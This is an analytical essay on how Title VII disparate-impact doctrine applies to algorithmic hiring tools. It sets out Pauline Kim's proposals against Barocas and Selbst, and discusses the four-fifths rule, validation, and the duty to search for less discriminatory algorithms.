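# Pauline Kim on How Title VII Should Apply to Automated Hiring

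## Title VII, hiring algorithms and Kim's disagreement with Barocas and Selbst

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US federal law against employment discrimination. It forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers some practices that exclude a group unintentionally. Many employers now use software to screen, score and rank applicants. This software has often been trained on records of past workers by a vendor, a company that builds or runs a hiring tool and supplies it to employers. Legal scholars have disagreed for about a decade over how much the statute can do when the software's results differ by race or sex.

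Pauline T. Kim, a professor of employment law at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks Title VII can deal with hiring algorithms if courts adapt a doctrine they developed for older selection methods. She made this argument in "Data-Driven Discrimination at Work" (2017) and developed it in "Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination" (2017), "Race-Aware Algorithms" (2022) and, with Emily Black, Solon Barocas and others, "Less Discriminatory Algorithms" (2024).

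### How a hiring model can disadvantage a group

For older employment tests, test professionals identified a skill that the work required and wrote questions to measure it. The developers of a hiring model instead collect data about people who have held or applied for similar jobs (the training data) and choose an outcome for the model to predict (the target variable). Because a computer cannot look for a "good employee", they substitute something countable, such as sales, production time or length of service. The software then searches the data for any characteristics that go together with that outcome, even if nobody has a theory of why they matter, and the finished model scores new applicants on them.

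*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, is the best-known catalogue of what can go wrong in this process. Solon Barocas studies machine learning and fairness, and Andrew Selbst is a lawyer and former circuit designer. They gave a shorter version to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015). In one of their examples, an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions as correct examples will keep rejecting such graduates. Thin data can also cause problems. If a company's records contain few older workers who excelled, and those few had unusual backgrounds, the model will mostly favor the backgrounds of the younger majority.

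Kim gives the example of Evolv, a company that found that the distance between home and workplace strongly predicted how long an employee would stay. Discrimination has shaped who lives where in many American cities, so a model that relied on distance would probably screen out applicants of some races more than others, even if its data did not include race. Evolv recognized this and left the factor out. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that other companies did use it. Kim points out that an employer could also use the finding to offer flexible hours or transit passes to people who live far away.

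Deleting race and sex from the data therefore solves little, since an address or a school can stand in for them. Kim adds that deletion can make matters worse. She imagines a dataset in which military service is associated with much better performance among Black workers and slightly worse performance among white workers. If most of the records belong to white workers and the model has no variable for race, it will lower the scores of all veterans, including Black veterans. The employer can correct the model when someone it hires performs poorly, but it won't discover this error because it never sees how a wrongly rejected applicant would have done.

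Kim sorts the resulting harms into four types. An employer may use a model as cover for deliberate discrimination. An error in one person's record may lead an employer to reject that person. A model may have a statistical bias, meaning that faulty data or construction makes it systematically wrong about a group. An accurate model may still reproduce structural disadvantage. For example, where coworkers harass women and refuse to cooperate with them, a model may correctly predict that women will produce less. Kim uses the term *classification bias* for sorting or scoring workers in ways that worsen inequality along the lines of race, sex or other protected traits.

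### The two established theories

American courts recognize two kinds of discrimination under Title VII. One is disparate treatment, in which an employer acts against someone because of a protected trait. The worker makes an initial showing, the employer gives a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. Choosing a model because it rejected women would be disparate treatment, with the model's score as the pretext, though this might be hard to prove. Barocas and Selbst expected such cases to be rare, because employment discrimination is already so difficult to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from building an elaborate system to hide it.

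Kim's other three harms can occur without intent, so the natural theory for them is disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court first recognized this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on written tests, which shut out Black workers at a higher rate. The Court held that the company could not keep these requirements unless they had "a demonstrable relationship to successful performance" of the job, and that good intentions did not excuse practices that worked as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups.

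A disparate-impact claim now has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, usually by comparing the share of each group's applicants whom the practice advances (the selection rate). The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" (the job-relatedness defense). If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's legitimate interest with less disparate impact.

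Suppose a retailer ranks applicants by how long a model predicts they will stay, and the model relies heavily on commuting distance. Rejected applicants would show that the model advances fewer Black candidates than white ones. The retailer would answer that turnover is expensive and that people who live nearby stay longer. The applicants might then propose the same model without the distance variable, and the parties would argue over how much accuracy the retailer would lose.

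The burdens in this sequence result from a disagreement between the Supreme Court and Congress. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska, where white workers held most of the skilled jobs and nonwhite workers most of the unskilled ones. The Court rejected the plaintiffs' statistics because comparing the two workforces did not show who was qualified and available for the skilled jobs. It also made such suits harder to win in general. Plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice behind a disparity. The employer then had only to produce evidence that the practice served its legitimate goals "in a significant way", while the plaintiffs kept the burden of persuasion. Any alternative they proposed had to be equally effective, taking cost into account.

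Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII as section 703(k) and required the employer to prove the job-relatedness defense. Plaintiffs must still identify a particular practice, unless the parts of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", in which case a court may treat the process as one practice. That exception could matter for a model whose variables interact in ways nobody can separate. Congress restored the law on alternative practices to what it was on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Courts had not agreed by then on what a plaintiff had to show, so, as Kim observes, the Act left that question open.

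### Why Barocas and Selbst thought the statute would fail

Barocas and Selbst are pessimistic about the second step. Where nobody can show intent, disparate impact is the best hope for people whom data mining excludes. But under court decisions and the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a practice can qualify as a business necessity when its results predict future employment outcomes. Because data mining finds such predictors, they conclude that Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even though the correlations will often reflect historic prejudice, discrimination by other people, or flaws in the data.

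Barocas and Selbst say this conclusion holds unless there is "a reasonably practical way to demonstrate that these discoveries are spurious". A plaintiff who could show that a correlation was an accident of the dataset would defeat the defense, but Barocas and Selbst think there may be no workable way to show it.

In their testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst say a court would first ask whether the trait the employer wants is sufficiently related to the job. An employer can lose at this step, for example if it rejected an applicant over signs of a criminal record for a job where criminal history is irrelevant. The next step is validation, which is evidence that a selection tool measures or predicts something that matters for the job. Under the Guidelines, an employer can offer data showing that the tool's results predict important elements of job performance, or that they track a trait,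 such as honesty, that matters for the work. Either way, the employer needs a statistically significant correlation, but the tool does not have to be perfect.

Barocas and Selbst therefore divide biased models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Existing law can in theory deal with a faulty model, because it may fail validation. The commuting model is a harder case because it disadvantages a group by being accurate about something the employer may legitimately care about, so there is good reason to think it valid under the Guidelines.

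Barocas and Selbst's claim is narrower than the phrase about blessing suggests on its own, and Kim quotes the phrase without the condition when she rejects it. The two sides are fairly close on the practical difficulty. Kim also thinks that plaintiffs could rarely expose a spurious correlation, since they would have to trace and audit enormous datasets that the developers would call proprietary. But unlike Barocas and Selbst, she concludes that the employer should have to show that the correlation is not spurious.

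### Kim's reading of section 703(a)(2)

Kim first objects that Barocas and Selbst apply a doctrine that courts developed for other practices, largely seniority systems and written tests in the early disparate-impact cases. The employment scholar Michael Selmi has argued that in those cases the practice was easy to identify and the employer's rationale was easy to state, and that plaintiffs have seldom won in other kinds of cases. The Guidelines borrow their validation standards from professional psychology, and Kim calls those standards "simply irrelevant" to models that rest on no psychological theory.

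Kim's larger objection is that Barocas and Selbst assume Title VII forbids only disparate treatment and disparate impact, as courts now understand them. Section 703(a)(1) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire, to discharge or "otherwise to discriminate against any individual" because of a protected trait. Section 703(a)(2) makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities" because of such a trait. Lawyers usually take the first paragraph to cover disparate treatment and the second to cover disparate impact, but Kim thinks the wording of the second covers more than that.

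She begins by contrasting the verbs in the two paragraphs. Those in 703(a)(1) describe things an employer does to a particular person, while those in 703(a)(2), limiting, segregating and classifying, describe things it does to people in groups, along some general dimension. The second paragraph also focuses on consequences. It covers classifications that tend to deprive people of opportunities on a protected basis, whether or not the employer classified them *by* race or sex. The word "classify" describes rather well what a scoring model does, though Congress was not thinking of data mining in 1964.

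Kim next points out that the terms "disparate impact", "business necessity" and "job related" appear in section 703(k) but not in section 703(a)(2). *Griggs* relied mostly on the purpose of the Act and cited 703(a)(2) only in a footnote. The majority opinions in the next three disparate-impact cases did not cite the paragraph, though the Court later grounded the doctrine there. When Congress codified disparate impact in 1991, it added a new subsection and left 703(a)(2) unchanged. Kim infers that the older paragraph may have meaning beyond the codified doctrine.

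She cites a footnote in *Wards Cove* as judicial support. The canneries assigned cannery and noncannery workers to separate dormitories and mess halls, so the living quarters were racially divided, as the jobs were. The Court said its ruling did not prevent workers from challenging those facilities under 703(a)(2) "without showing a disparate impact on hiring or promotion". Kim takes this to mean that 703(a)(2) might support a claim against a neutral classification (cannery or noncannery) that harmed workers because of race, even if the disparate-impact claim over jobs failed. She concedes that the language is ambiguous.

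### How well the reading stands up

The greatest difficulty is in the opening words of section 703(k), which Kim does not quote. They provide that a plaintiff establishes an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact" *only if* the plaintiff satisfies the terms that follow, which also give the employer a chance to prove job-relatedness as a defense. Congress titled that part of the 1991 Act "Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases". The natural inference is that 703(a)(2) contains the prohibition and 703(k) sets out how to prove a violation when the complaint is about effects. On that view, Congress had reason to leave 703(a)(2) unchanged, because it still needed the prohibition.

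Kim could reply that a classification-bias claim is not "based on disparate impact" and so falls outside the restriction, but her own account makes that hard to maintain. She writes that classification bias, like disparate impact, concerns neutral practices with disproportionately adverse effects, and that intent matters in neither. If a plaintiff could avoid 703(k) by pleading the same facts under another name, the words "only if" would restrict almost nothing, since nearly every selection practice classifies applicants in some way.

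The other textual arguments are weaker than they look. Both paragraphs of section 703(a) protect "any individual", which counts against reading the second as being about groups. The *Wards Cove* footnote was an aside that predates section 703(k). A simpler explanation for it is that workers may sue over segregated housing as a harm in itself, whether or not they can also prove a disparity in hiring. The footnote does not imply that the employer would lose its usual defense. Section 703(a)(2) also requires that the deprivation be "because of" a protected trait. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in a 2015 housing case, argued that these words require the trait to be the employer's reason for acting, and that *Griggs* was wrong from the start. A judge who found that persuasive would reject a reading even broader than the one in *Griggs*.

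A court that accepted this reading would find no defense in 703(a)(2) alone for an employer whose model is sound and useful. Kim would let the employer justify its model, but she would have to ask courts to invent that defense, much as the *Griggs* Court did, even though Congress has since written one a few subsections later.

In 2017, Kim cited no court that had adopted her view, and none appears to have done so since. The EEOC also used the ordinary framework in a 2023 technical-assistance document on algorithms. It asked whether "selection procedures" have a disproportionately large negative effect on a protected group, and called this disparate impact.

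Kim's position does not depend on that reading, however. As an alternative, she proposes that courts keep disparate-impact doctrine and adjust it to the ways that models go wrong, and she argues for the same rules under either approach. Developers should preserve data on race and sex so that someone can test the model. Plaintiffs should be able to prove a disparity from the way the model sorts its own training data. An employer should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, because every data-mining model rests on some correlation, and a defense that required only a correlation would always succeed. And an employer should not be liable for a biased model if the whole selection process produces no disparity.

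This second route is much safer, at least for the rule that matters most in Kim's dispute with Barocas and Selbst. Section 703(k) already places the burden of proof on the employer, and Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity" in terms of correlation. A court could demand better evidence from an employer by interpreting those words, without having to find a third kind of discrimination in the statute.

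## What an employer should have to prove

An employer has to justify a hiring tool only after a plaintiff has shown that the tool causes a disparity. The best-known test for a disparity is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines that the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. An investigator divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treats a result below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool advances 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. The ratio is 0.60, so the tool fails the test.

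### Measuring the disparity

Many developers treat the four-fifths rule as the legal definition of discrimination. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls it the "dominant legal test". Pauline Kim and Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist at MIT, think this is a mistake. They explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. Courts have generally declined to adopt it, and a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove a disparate impact. Webber discussed the rule in *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule* (2023), after Raghavan and Kim both appeared at an EEOC hearing on January 31, 2023.

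The rule's most obvious fault is ignoring sample size. If the tool had advanced 5 of 10 applicants in group A and 3 of 10 in group B, the ratio would again be 0.60, but moving one place from group A to group B would make the rates equal. Courts therefore usually ask whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance. But *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, points out that in a large enough dataset even a difference of half a percentage point can be significant. One federal appeals court held in 2014 that a plaintiff who showed a statistically significant disparity did not also have to show that it was large enough to matter in practice.

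Raghavan and Kim's further objections apply to every test that only compares selection rates. The four-fifths ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. A process that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes, although the gap in the second case affects far more people. Many models also produce a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. An employer could pick a cutoff at which both groups pass equally often, even though the model ranks one group well above the other. If recruiters then call people in order of rank, the test doesn't detect the disadvantage. And when a tool searches a job platform and suggests ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so it is unclear whom to count.

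These tests also don't measure accuracy, so a model that scored people at random would pass. The results depend on the data used. A model may pass with applicants in New York and fail with applicants in Atlanta, and a vendor that tests its own product can raise a group's selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data.

This matters because developers use the tests while building models. They often check the selection rates, remove variables that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may make the model fairer, but it may also prevent a plaintiff from making the first showing, in which case no court will consider whether the model is any good.

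Raghavan and Kim would keep comparing selection rates, partly because the comparison does not rely on past performance ratings, which may be biased. Before a tool goes into use, they would also have the developer report its overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group (differential validity), and whether people from different groups who receive the same score perform equally well (subgroup calibration). These checks have to come early because they require records of how people performed, which an employer never has for the applicants it rejects. They would not grant firms legal immunity for passing the checks, since that would encourage firms to choose convenient data.

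In 2017, Kim proposed a rule for what plaintiffs must show first. Courts usually compare the people in the jobs at issue with the qualified population in the relevant labor market, and the parties argue over who is qualified and how far the market extends. Kim thinks much of this is unnecessary for a data-mined model, because its developers have already assumed that the training data represent the people it will be used to evaluate. Under Kim's rule, plaintiffs would meet their initial burden by showing that the model disadvantages a group when run on those data. If it doesn't, they could still rely on the model's results in actual use, because real applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

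This rule favors plaintiffs, and it is in tension with the later point that a result on one dataset may not hold on another. An employer could object that its applicants are unlike the people in the training data, but this would be risky because the employer will soon have to claim that the model makes good predictions about those same applicants. Section 703(k) is a bigger obstacle, because it requires the plaintiff to show that the employer uses a practice that "causes a disparate impact", and a court might well want evidence of an effect on real applicants.

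### Why a correlation is not enough

If the plaintiff makes this showing, the employer can raise the job-relatedness defense. For a written test, a correlation between scores and job performance was real evidence, because the test's designers could have turned out to be wrong. But data-mining software chooses variables because they correlate with the target variable, so Kim says it is a tautology to ask afterward whether the model is correlated with the job.

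That is slightly too strong. A model can fit its training data and then fail on new people, so a correlation in fresh data does show that the model can predict beyond the data it was trained on. But it does not explain why the model works, and it will not reveal an error in both sets of data, such as biased performance ratings.

Kim would have the employer prove that the model is free of statistical bias, meaning that the records are accurate, the people in them are representative, and the way the developers built the model has not skewed its results. The employer would also have to prove that the model is substantively meaningful, so a court would need to know what the model measures and how that relates to the job.

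One of her examples is a study which found that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. Choosing a browser is unlikely to make people more dedicated. Some unobserved trait might explain both the choice and the loyalty, or the pattern might be a coincidence. Coincidence seems even more likely in her other example, a correlation between "liking" curly fries on Facebook and higher intelligence. An employer that relied on either pattern could show that the correlation existed without being able to explain it.

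Some models are so opaque that nobody can tell which variables drive the results. Kim says people then cannot debate whether it is acceptable to rely on those variables, as they could with an interpretable model, so the employer should not be able to defend the model merely because it captures a statistical relationship. Courts often defer to employers about the skills a job requires, but she sees no reason for them to defer here, when the employer never considered why the criteria matter.

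Kim thinks the employer should carry this burden because it has better access to the data and the model than any plaintiff. An employer that bought the tool from a vendor may not know how the developers collected the data or whom they sampled, but it can ask the vendor before buying.

Kim's first recommendation to the EEOC, in *Testimony of Pauline Kim* at the January 2023 hearing, was to make clear that an employer cannot defend a tool that has a disparate impact by citing correlations alone. The employer should have to show that the developers used accurate, representative and unbiased data, and that the model "actually measures job-relevant skills and abilities".

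The last requirement seems stricter than her position in 2017. Under the earlier version, the retailer whose model prefers applicants who live nearby could show that long commutes cause people to quit. The court would then have to decide whether that was a legitimate reason to reject applicants who live far away, and Kim did not say how it should decide. Under the later version, the retailer would probably lose, because living nearby is neither a skill nor an ability. The difference is important because Barocas and Selbst worried most about this kind of accurate but exclusionary model.

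*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) gives some support to the stricter version. The employer in that case defended minimum heights and weights for prison guards as a way of ensuring strength, and the Supreme Court answered that an employer that needs strong workers can test their strength directly.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, give a more definite account of what can be wrong with a correlation. Their article takes the form of a fictional court opinion about a police department in a city of animals, where species counts as race. The department hires applicants whom a model expects to perform well. The model never sees an applicant's species, but it heavily favors carnivores. The opinion uses four officers to illustrate the problem:

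| Officer | Group | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The scores correlate with performance, since the officers with 150 perform better on average than those with 100. But the model gives both carnivores one score and both herbivores another, so it provides no information beyond their species. With a cutoff of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

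The fictional court requires the department to explain why its model predicts performance, because the department is best able to understand the model. If applicants' favorite songs affect their scores, for example, the department might show that up-tempo music motivates officers to exercise. The court wavers on how much explanation it requires. It says that a causal explanation is not "absolutely required", but later says that it will not accept an incomprehensible model as a business necessity.

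Grimmelmann and Westreich cite Kim's article and reason much as she does, but they ask the narrower question of whether the model is a disguised way of sorting people by group. Statistical tests, such as a check of differential validity, can help to answer it. The police model would fail that check because its scores do not distinguish good officers from bad ones within either group. The commuting model might pass if long commutes lead people of every race to quit.

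### Validation under the Uniform Guidelines

The Guidelines, which the federal government has since moved to withdraw, give employers three ways to validate a selection procedure. In *content* validation, the employer shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. In *construct* validation, it shows that the test measures a trait important for doing the job well. In *criterion-related* validation, it shows a statistical relationship between test scores and a measure of job performance, generally at the 5% significance level. Scherer and colleagues think only criterion-related validation is plausible for most algorithms, which neither sample the work nor start from a theory about a trait.

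A criterion-related study requires a job analysis as well as a correlation. Specialists first interview workers and supervisors, watch the work and identify its important duties. The employer then needs sound measures of how well people perform those duties. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. An employer whose model predicts length of service could fail for a similar reason if it cannot connect length of service to an important part of the job. Existing law is therefore harder to satisfy than Kim implies when she speaks of a tautology.

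The Guidelines are weak in how they treat the variables used to make the prediction. As Scherer and colleagues observe, nobody designing a paper test would have given workers hundreds of random questions to see which answers happened to correlate with good work. The Guidelines therefore had little need to require a reason for each question. As a result, a data-mined model can meet the statistical standard with variables that nobody can connect to the job.

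In 2017 Kim dismissed the Guidelines as irrelevant to such models. In her testimony she said only that they do not address some problems, such as predictive variables with no clear link to job performance and models that an employer cannot explain. The milder criticism is more accurate, because the rules on job analysis and performance measures still make sense for choosing a target variable. Grimmelmann and Westreich's court also keeps part of the Guidelines. It accepts content and construct validation, which involve some explanation of why the test works, but rejects purely statistical proof.

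Scherer and colleagues would tie validity to the essential and important functions of the job. To decide whether a correlation is legally meaningful, courts would use a flexible test of reasonableness instead of fixed significance tests. They agree with Kim that a significant correlation should not be enough on its own. But their test could also help employers, because a judge could find a plaintiff's statistically significant disparity too small to matter. Employers would also have less to prove than under Kim's proposal. She wants proof that no problem in the data or the model's construction is biasing the results, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove this for a dataset with thousands of variables. In practice a court would probably accept evidence of a careful search for such problems, which would bring the two proposals closer together.

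### The bottom-line defense

In one concession to employers, Kim would let them defend a biased model by showing that the larger selection process it is part of produces no disparity overall. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defense by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

The employer in *Teal* used a written exam as the first step toward promotion, and Black candidates passed at a much lower rate than white candidates. It then chose a disproportionate number of Black candidates from among those who passed, so that it promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates who had taken the exam and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that this did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects individuals. The Black candidates who failed had lost the chance to compete on job-related criteria, however well other Black candidates did later.

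Kim gives two kinds of reason for a different rule, the first of which concerns the model itself. A variable that disadvantages a group on its own may not do so in combination with others, so it often makes sense to judge the model as a whole. This need not conflict with *Teal*, since section 703(k) already lets a court treat inseparable elements as one practice.

Her other reasons concern a model that is only one step in the process, and here the conflict is direct. She argues that the harm from a biased model is systemic, so it is less of a concern when the whole system produces no disparity. She also worries that an employer liable for every step may avoid looking for bias or give up data tools altogether. She thinks an employer that can rely on the final result has a reason to audit and improve its process.

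The argument about incentives is reasonable, but it does not rebut the Court's point about individuals. If a model wrongly rejects a Black applicant, that person gains nothing when a recruiter later favors another Black applicant. A white applicant might also bring a disparate-treatment claim over the recruiter's decision. The defense would depend entirely on comparing selection rates, and Raghavan and Kim later showed how much such a comparison can miss. Lower courts could not adopt the defense anyway, because *Teal* binds them.

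### Whether the doctrine needs to change

Pauline Kim's proposals rest on the assumption that courts must adjust disparate-impact doctrine for algorithms. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), Yunsieg P. Kim and Jacob Eisler argue that the doctrine already fits algorithms better than human decisions. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, investigators can rerun it with altered inputs, and a plaintiff can identify it as a single process. Human decisions are much harder to challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million claims against Wal-Mart proceed together because thousands of managers had used their discretion in different ways.

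Successful lawsuits are rarer than one would expect if the law fits this well. Yunsieg P. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm has assessed them, and they see only their own result, not each group's selection rates. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers submit fictitious applications and sue over the results, requiring employers to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to audit those outcomes.

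One example they give of the view they reject is Pauline Kim's description of disparate-impact doctrine as "a poor fit." But two pages later, she wrote that disparate impact does apply and that the theory can meet the challenge with some adjustments. She also told the EEOC that applicants often do not know when employers are using these tools, and she called for more transparency. Both sides think an employer should have a hard time defending a model it cannot explain.

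Pauline Kim differs from Yunsieg P. Kim and Eisler over whether courts will reach that result without a change in the law. Yunsieg P. Kim and Eisler say the employer must explain why its model needs its particular variables and weights. They do not address the Guidelines, under which a significant correlation with an important measure of performance can be enough. Their account of the job-relatedness defense therefore depends on a rule very like the one Pauline Kim has been asking courts and the EEOC to adopt. Better information would allow more plaintiffs to show a disparity, but many would still lose if courts kept accepting correlation as a justification.

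## The duty to look for a less discriminatory algorithm

In the third step of a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative. This step is little help to someone rejected by a hiring model. To propose a better model, the plaintiff needs the existing model, its training data, and a record of what the developers wanted to predict and the choices they made. Companies resist handing these over, and some never wrote the choices down. The plaintiff must then pay experts to build and test other models.

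Courts also want proof that the alternative would work. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), a federal appeals court did not think it was enough to show that a type of practice generally has less adverse impact. Even a plaintiff who builds a better model may be told that switching costs too much, although the employer could have avoided that cost by finding the model earlier.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the employer search for a less discriminatory algorithm. Kim wrote the paper with four others, including Solon Barocas, one of the scholars she had criticized in 2017.

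### Equally accurate models with different effects

Many models usually perform equally well on the same prediction task but treat individuals and groups differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. A change that helps a disadvantaged group therefore need not reduce accuracy, although people often assume it must because they think each task has one best model. Black and colleagues illustrate multiplicity with ten people and a lowest achievable error rate of 10%. A model with that error rate is wrong about one person, who could be any of the ten, so there are ten equally accurate models.

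The tool in the earlier example advanced 250 of 500 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B, a ratio of 0.60. Suppose it is right about 80% of the applicants. A second model drops 40 of the people advanced from group A and adds 40 from group B, so it advances 210 and 190, a ratio of 0.90. If half the people in each set of 40 would do well in the job, the second model makes as many mistakes as the first and advances as many good candidates, so it is hard to call the first model's disparity necessary.

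The second model is a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), meaning it performs about as well as the one in use and has a smaller disparate impact. Someone has to decide how close the performance must be. Black and colleagues would treat two models as equivalent if they are interchangeable in practice for the organization using them.

Developers seldom find an LDA by accident. They decide what to predict, which data to collect, which variables to use and how many times to run through the training data. Black and colleagues compare making these choices to following one branch of a tree and leaving the rest unexplored. Developers already try several alternatives to improve accuracy, but if they don't also measure disparity, they won't notice a less discriminatory model when they build one.

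### How much a search can achieve

The article offers limited practical evidence, and neither of its main examples concerns hiring. In the first, Amanda Coston and two other researchers randomized parts of the modeling process for a tool that assessed criminal risk. They found models within 1% of the original's accuracy that reduced the disparity in selection rates between racial groups by over 10%. That may be a modest gain, since cutting the 20-point gap in the hiring example by a tenth would leave 18 points.

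The second example is Upstart, a lender whose model used information about borrowers' higher education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, the company let an independent monitor examine the model. The monitor found a disparate impact on Black applicants, then identified several other models that reduced the disparity and performed about as well.

An LDA works by distributing mistakes differently, so it can reduce disparities less when a model makes few mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 applicants are split evenly between two groups, and that 250 people in group A and 150 in group B would do well in the job. To advance 200 people from each group, a model would have to reject at least 50 good candidates in group A and advance at least 50 weak ones in group B. That is at least 100 mistakes, so no model more than 90% accurate could equalize the selection rates. Many real models are much less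 accurate than that, which leaves room to reduce disparities. But searching for an LDA helps least with the accurate, exclusionary models that most worried Barocas and Selbst.

Black and colleagues acknowledge this limit and others. Developers can't know in advance which change will help most, and a model that narrows the gap between white and Black applicants may widen another. In the conference version, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they add that a successful search may cost more than developers are willing or able to spend.

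Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Barocas examined the limits more formally in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, published in 2025. An expert who already knows how everyone in a dataset turned out can nearly always construct a model that would have done better on those people, but the improvement may disappear with new applicants. Both sides in a lawsuit would therefore need to test a proposed LDA on data that nobody used to build it. They also prove that searching for a model with less disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in the worst case, though they find that methods that need little computation often work well in practice. They conclude that a numerical definition of an LDA is not enough and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness, which Black and colleagues also propose.

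### Putting the search in the employer's defense

Under the proposal, an employer would still have to validate its model at the second step, but it would also have to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms before using the model. Black and colleagues rely on the word "necessity" in section 703(k). An employer can hardly say it needs a model if a reasonable search would have found another that works as well and has less disparate impact.

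In a reasonable search, the developer would first collect or infer people's race and sex so that it could measure disparities before the model goes into use and at intervals afterward. It would then try changes at several stages of development, adopt any less discriminatory algorithm it found, and record why it stopped looking. The developer would not have to find the least discriminatory model possible, and the effort required would depend on the cost of each change, the industry's best practices and the severity of the disparity.

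No court had ruled on such a duty when the article appeared, but Black and colleagues find support in older cases. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer could not prove business necessity unless there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" that would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts had adopted this rule by 1974. A year later, in *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court described the plaintiff's third step without disapproving of *Lorillard*. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, employers were to investigate alternatives as part of a validity study and make "a reasonable effort" to learn about them.

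After Congress rewrote the law in 1991, some courts continued to consider alternatives at the second step. *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993) concerned a ban on beards for delivery drivers, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The court required the employer to prove that no effective alternative would have less impact. The same appeals court took a similar approach in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006).

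These authorities make the proposal plausible but are not very strong. Section 703(k) requires the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative, and both later decisions come from the same appeals court. A judge might also ask why Congress included a third step if the employer must already address alternatives at the second. Black and colleagues answer that the third step would still cover anything a reasonable search missed, especially a completely different way of hiring. They also reject the complaint that employers would have to prove a negative, because an employer would only have to prove what it did to search for alternatives.

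Scherer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from model multiplicity in 2019. Because no developer can examine every possible model, they thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for missing a less discriminatory one. In their view, a court could order the employer to change its model in future, but the plaintiff would win at the third step only if the employer had "actually considered and rejected" the LDA. That rule favors employers that never measure disparity, since they will have no LDA to reject. A duty to search would remove this advantage, which is the strongest argument for imposing one.

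Kim's second recommendation to the EEOC, in her January 2023 testimony, was that it tell employers to explore less discriminatory alternatives when a tool has a disparate impact. That May, the EEOC issued guidance warning that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative it had considered during development, but the guidance did not say that employers had to look for one.

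### Whether a correction is itself discrimination

To prefer the second model in the example, the employer has to look at how both models affect each group. An applicant in group A who would have passed under the first model might call this disparate treatment.

The main authority for that objection is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White candidates did better than the others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. The city could have justified it only with a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would be liable if it kept the results, and the Court found the city had none.

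Barocas and Selbst warned that *Ricci* would obstruct reform. An employer might be free to fix a model while designing it, but once it began using the model, it would need that strong basis in evidence before correcting it. They thought it unrealistic to require an audit of every model before use, and that many problems would therefore emerge too late.

In 2017 Kim replied that *Ricci* protected identifiable people who had relied on an announced test. The firefighters knew the exams would decide their chances of promotion, and some had studied for months. The city discarded the results after they had earned them. Applicants have no similar claim to the continued use of a scoring model, which they have usually never seen and could not have prepared for. The *Ricci* opinion supports her, because the Court said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every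 race.

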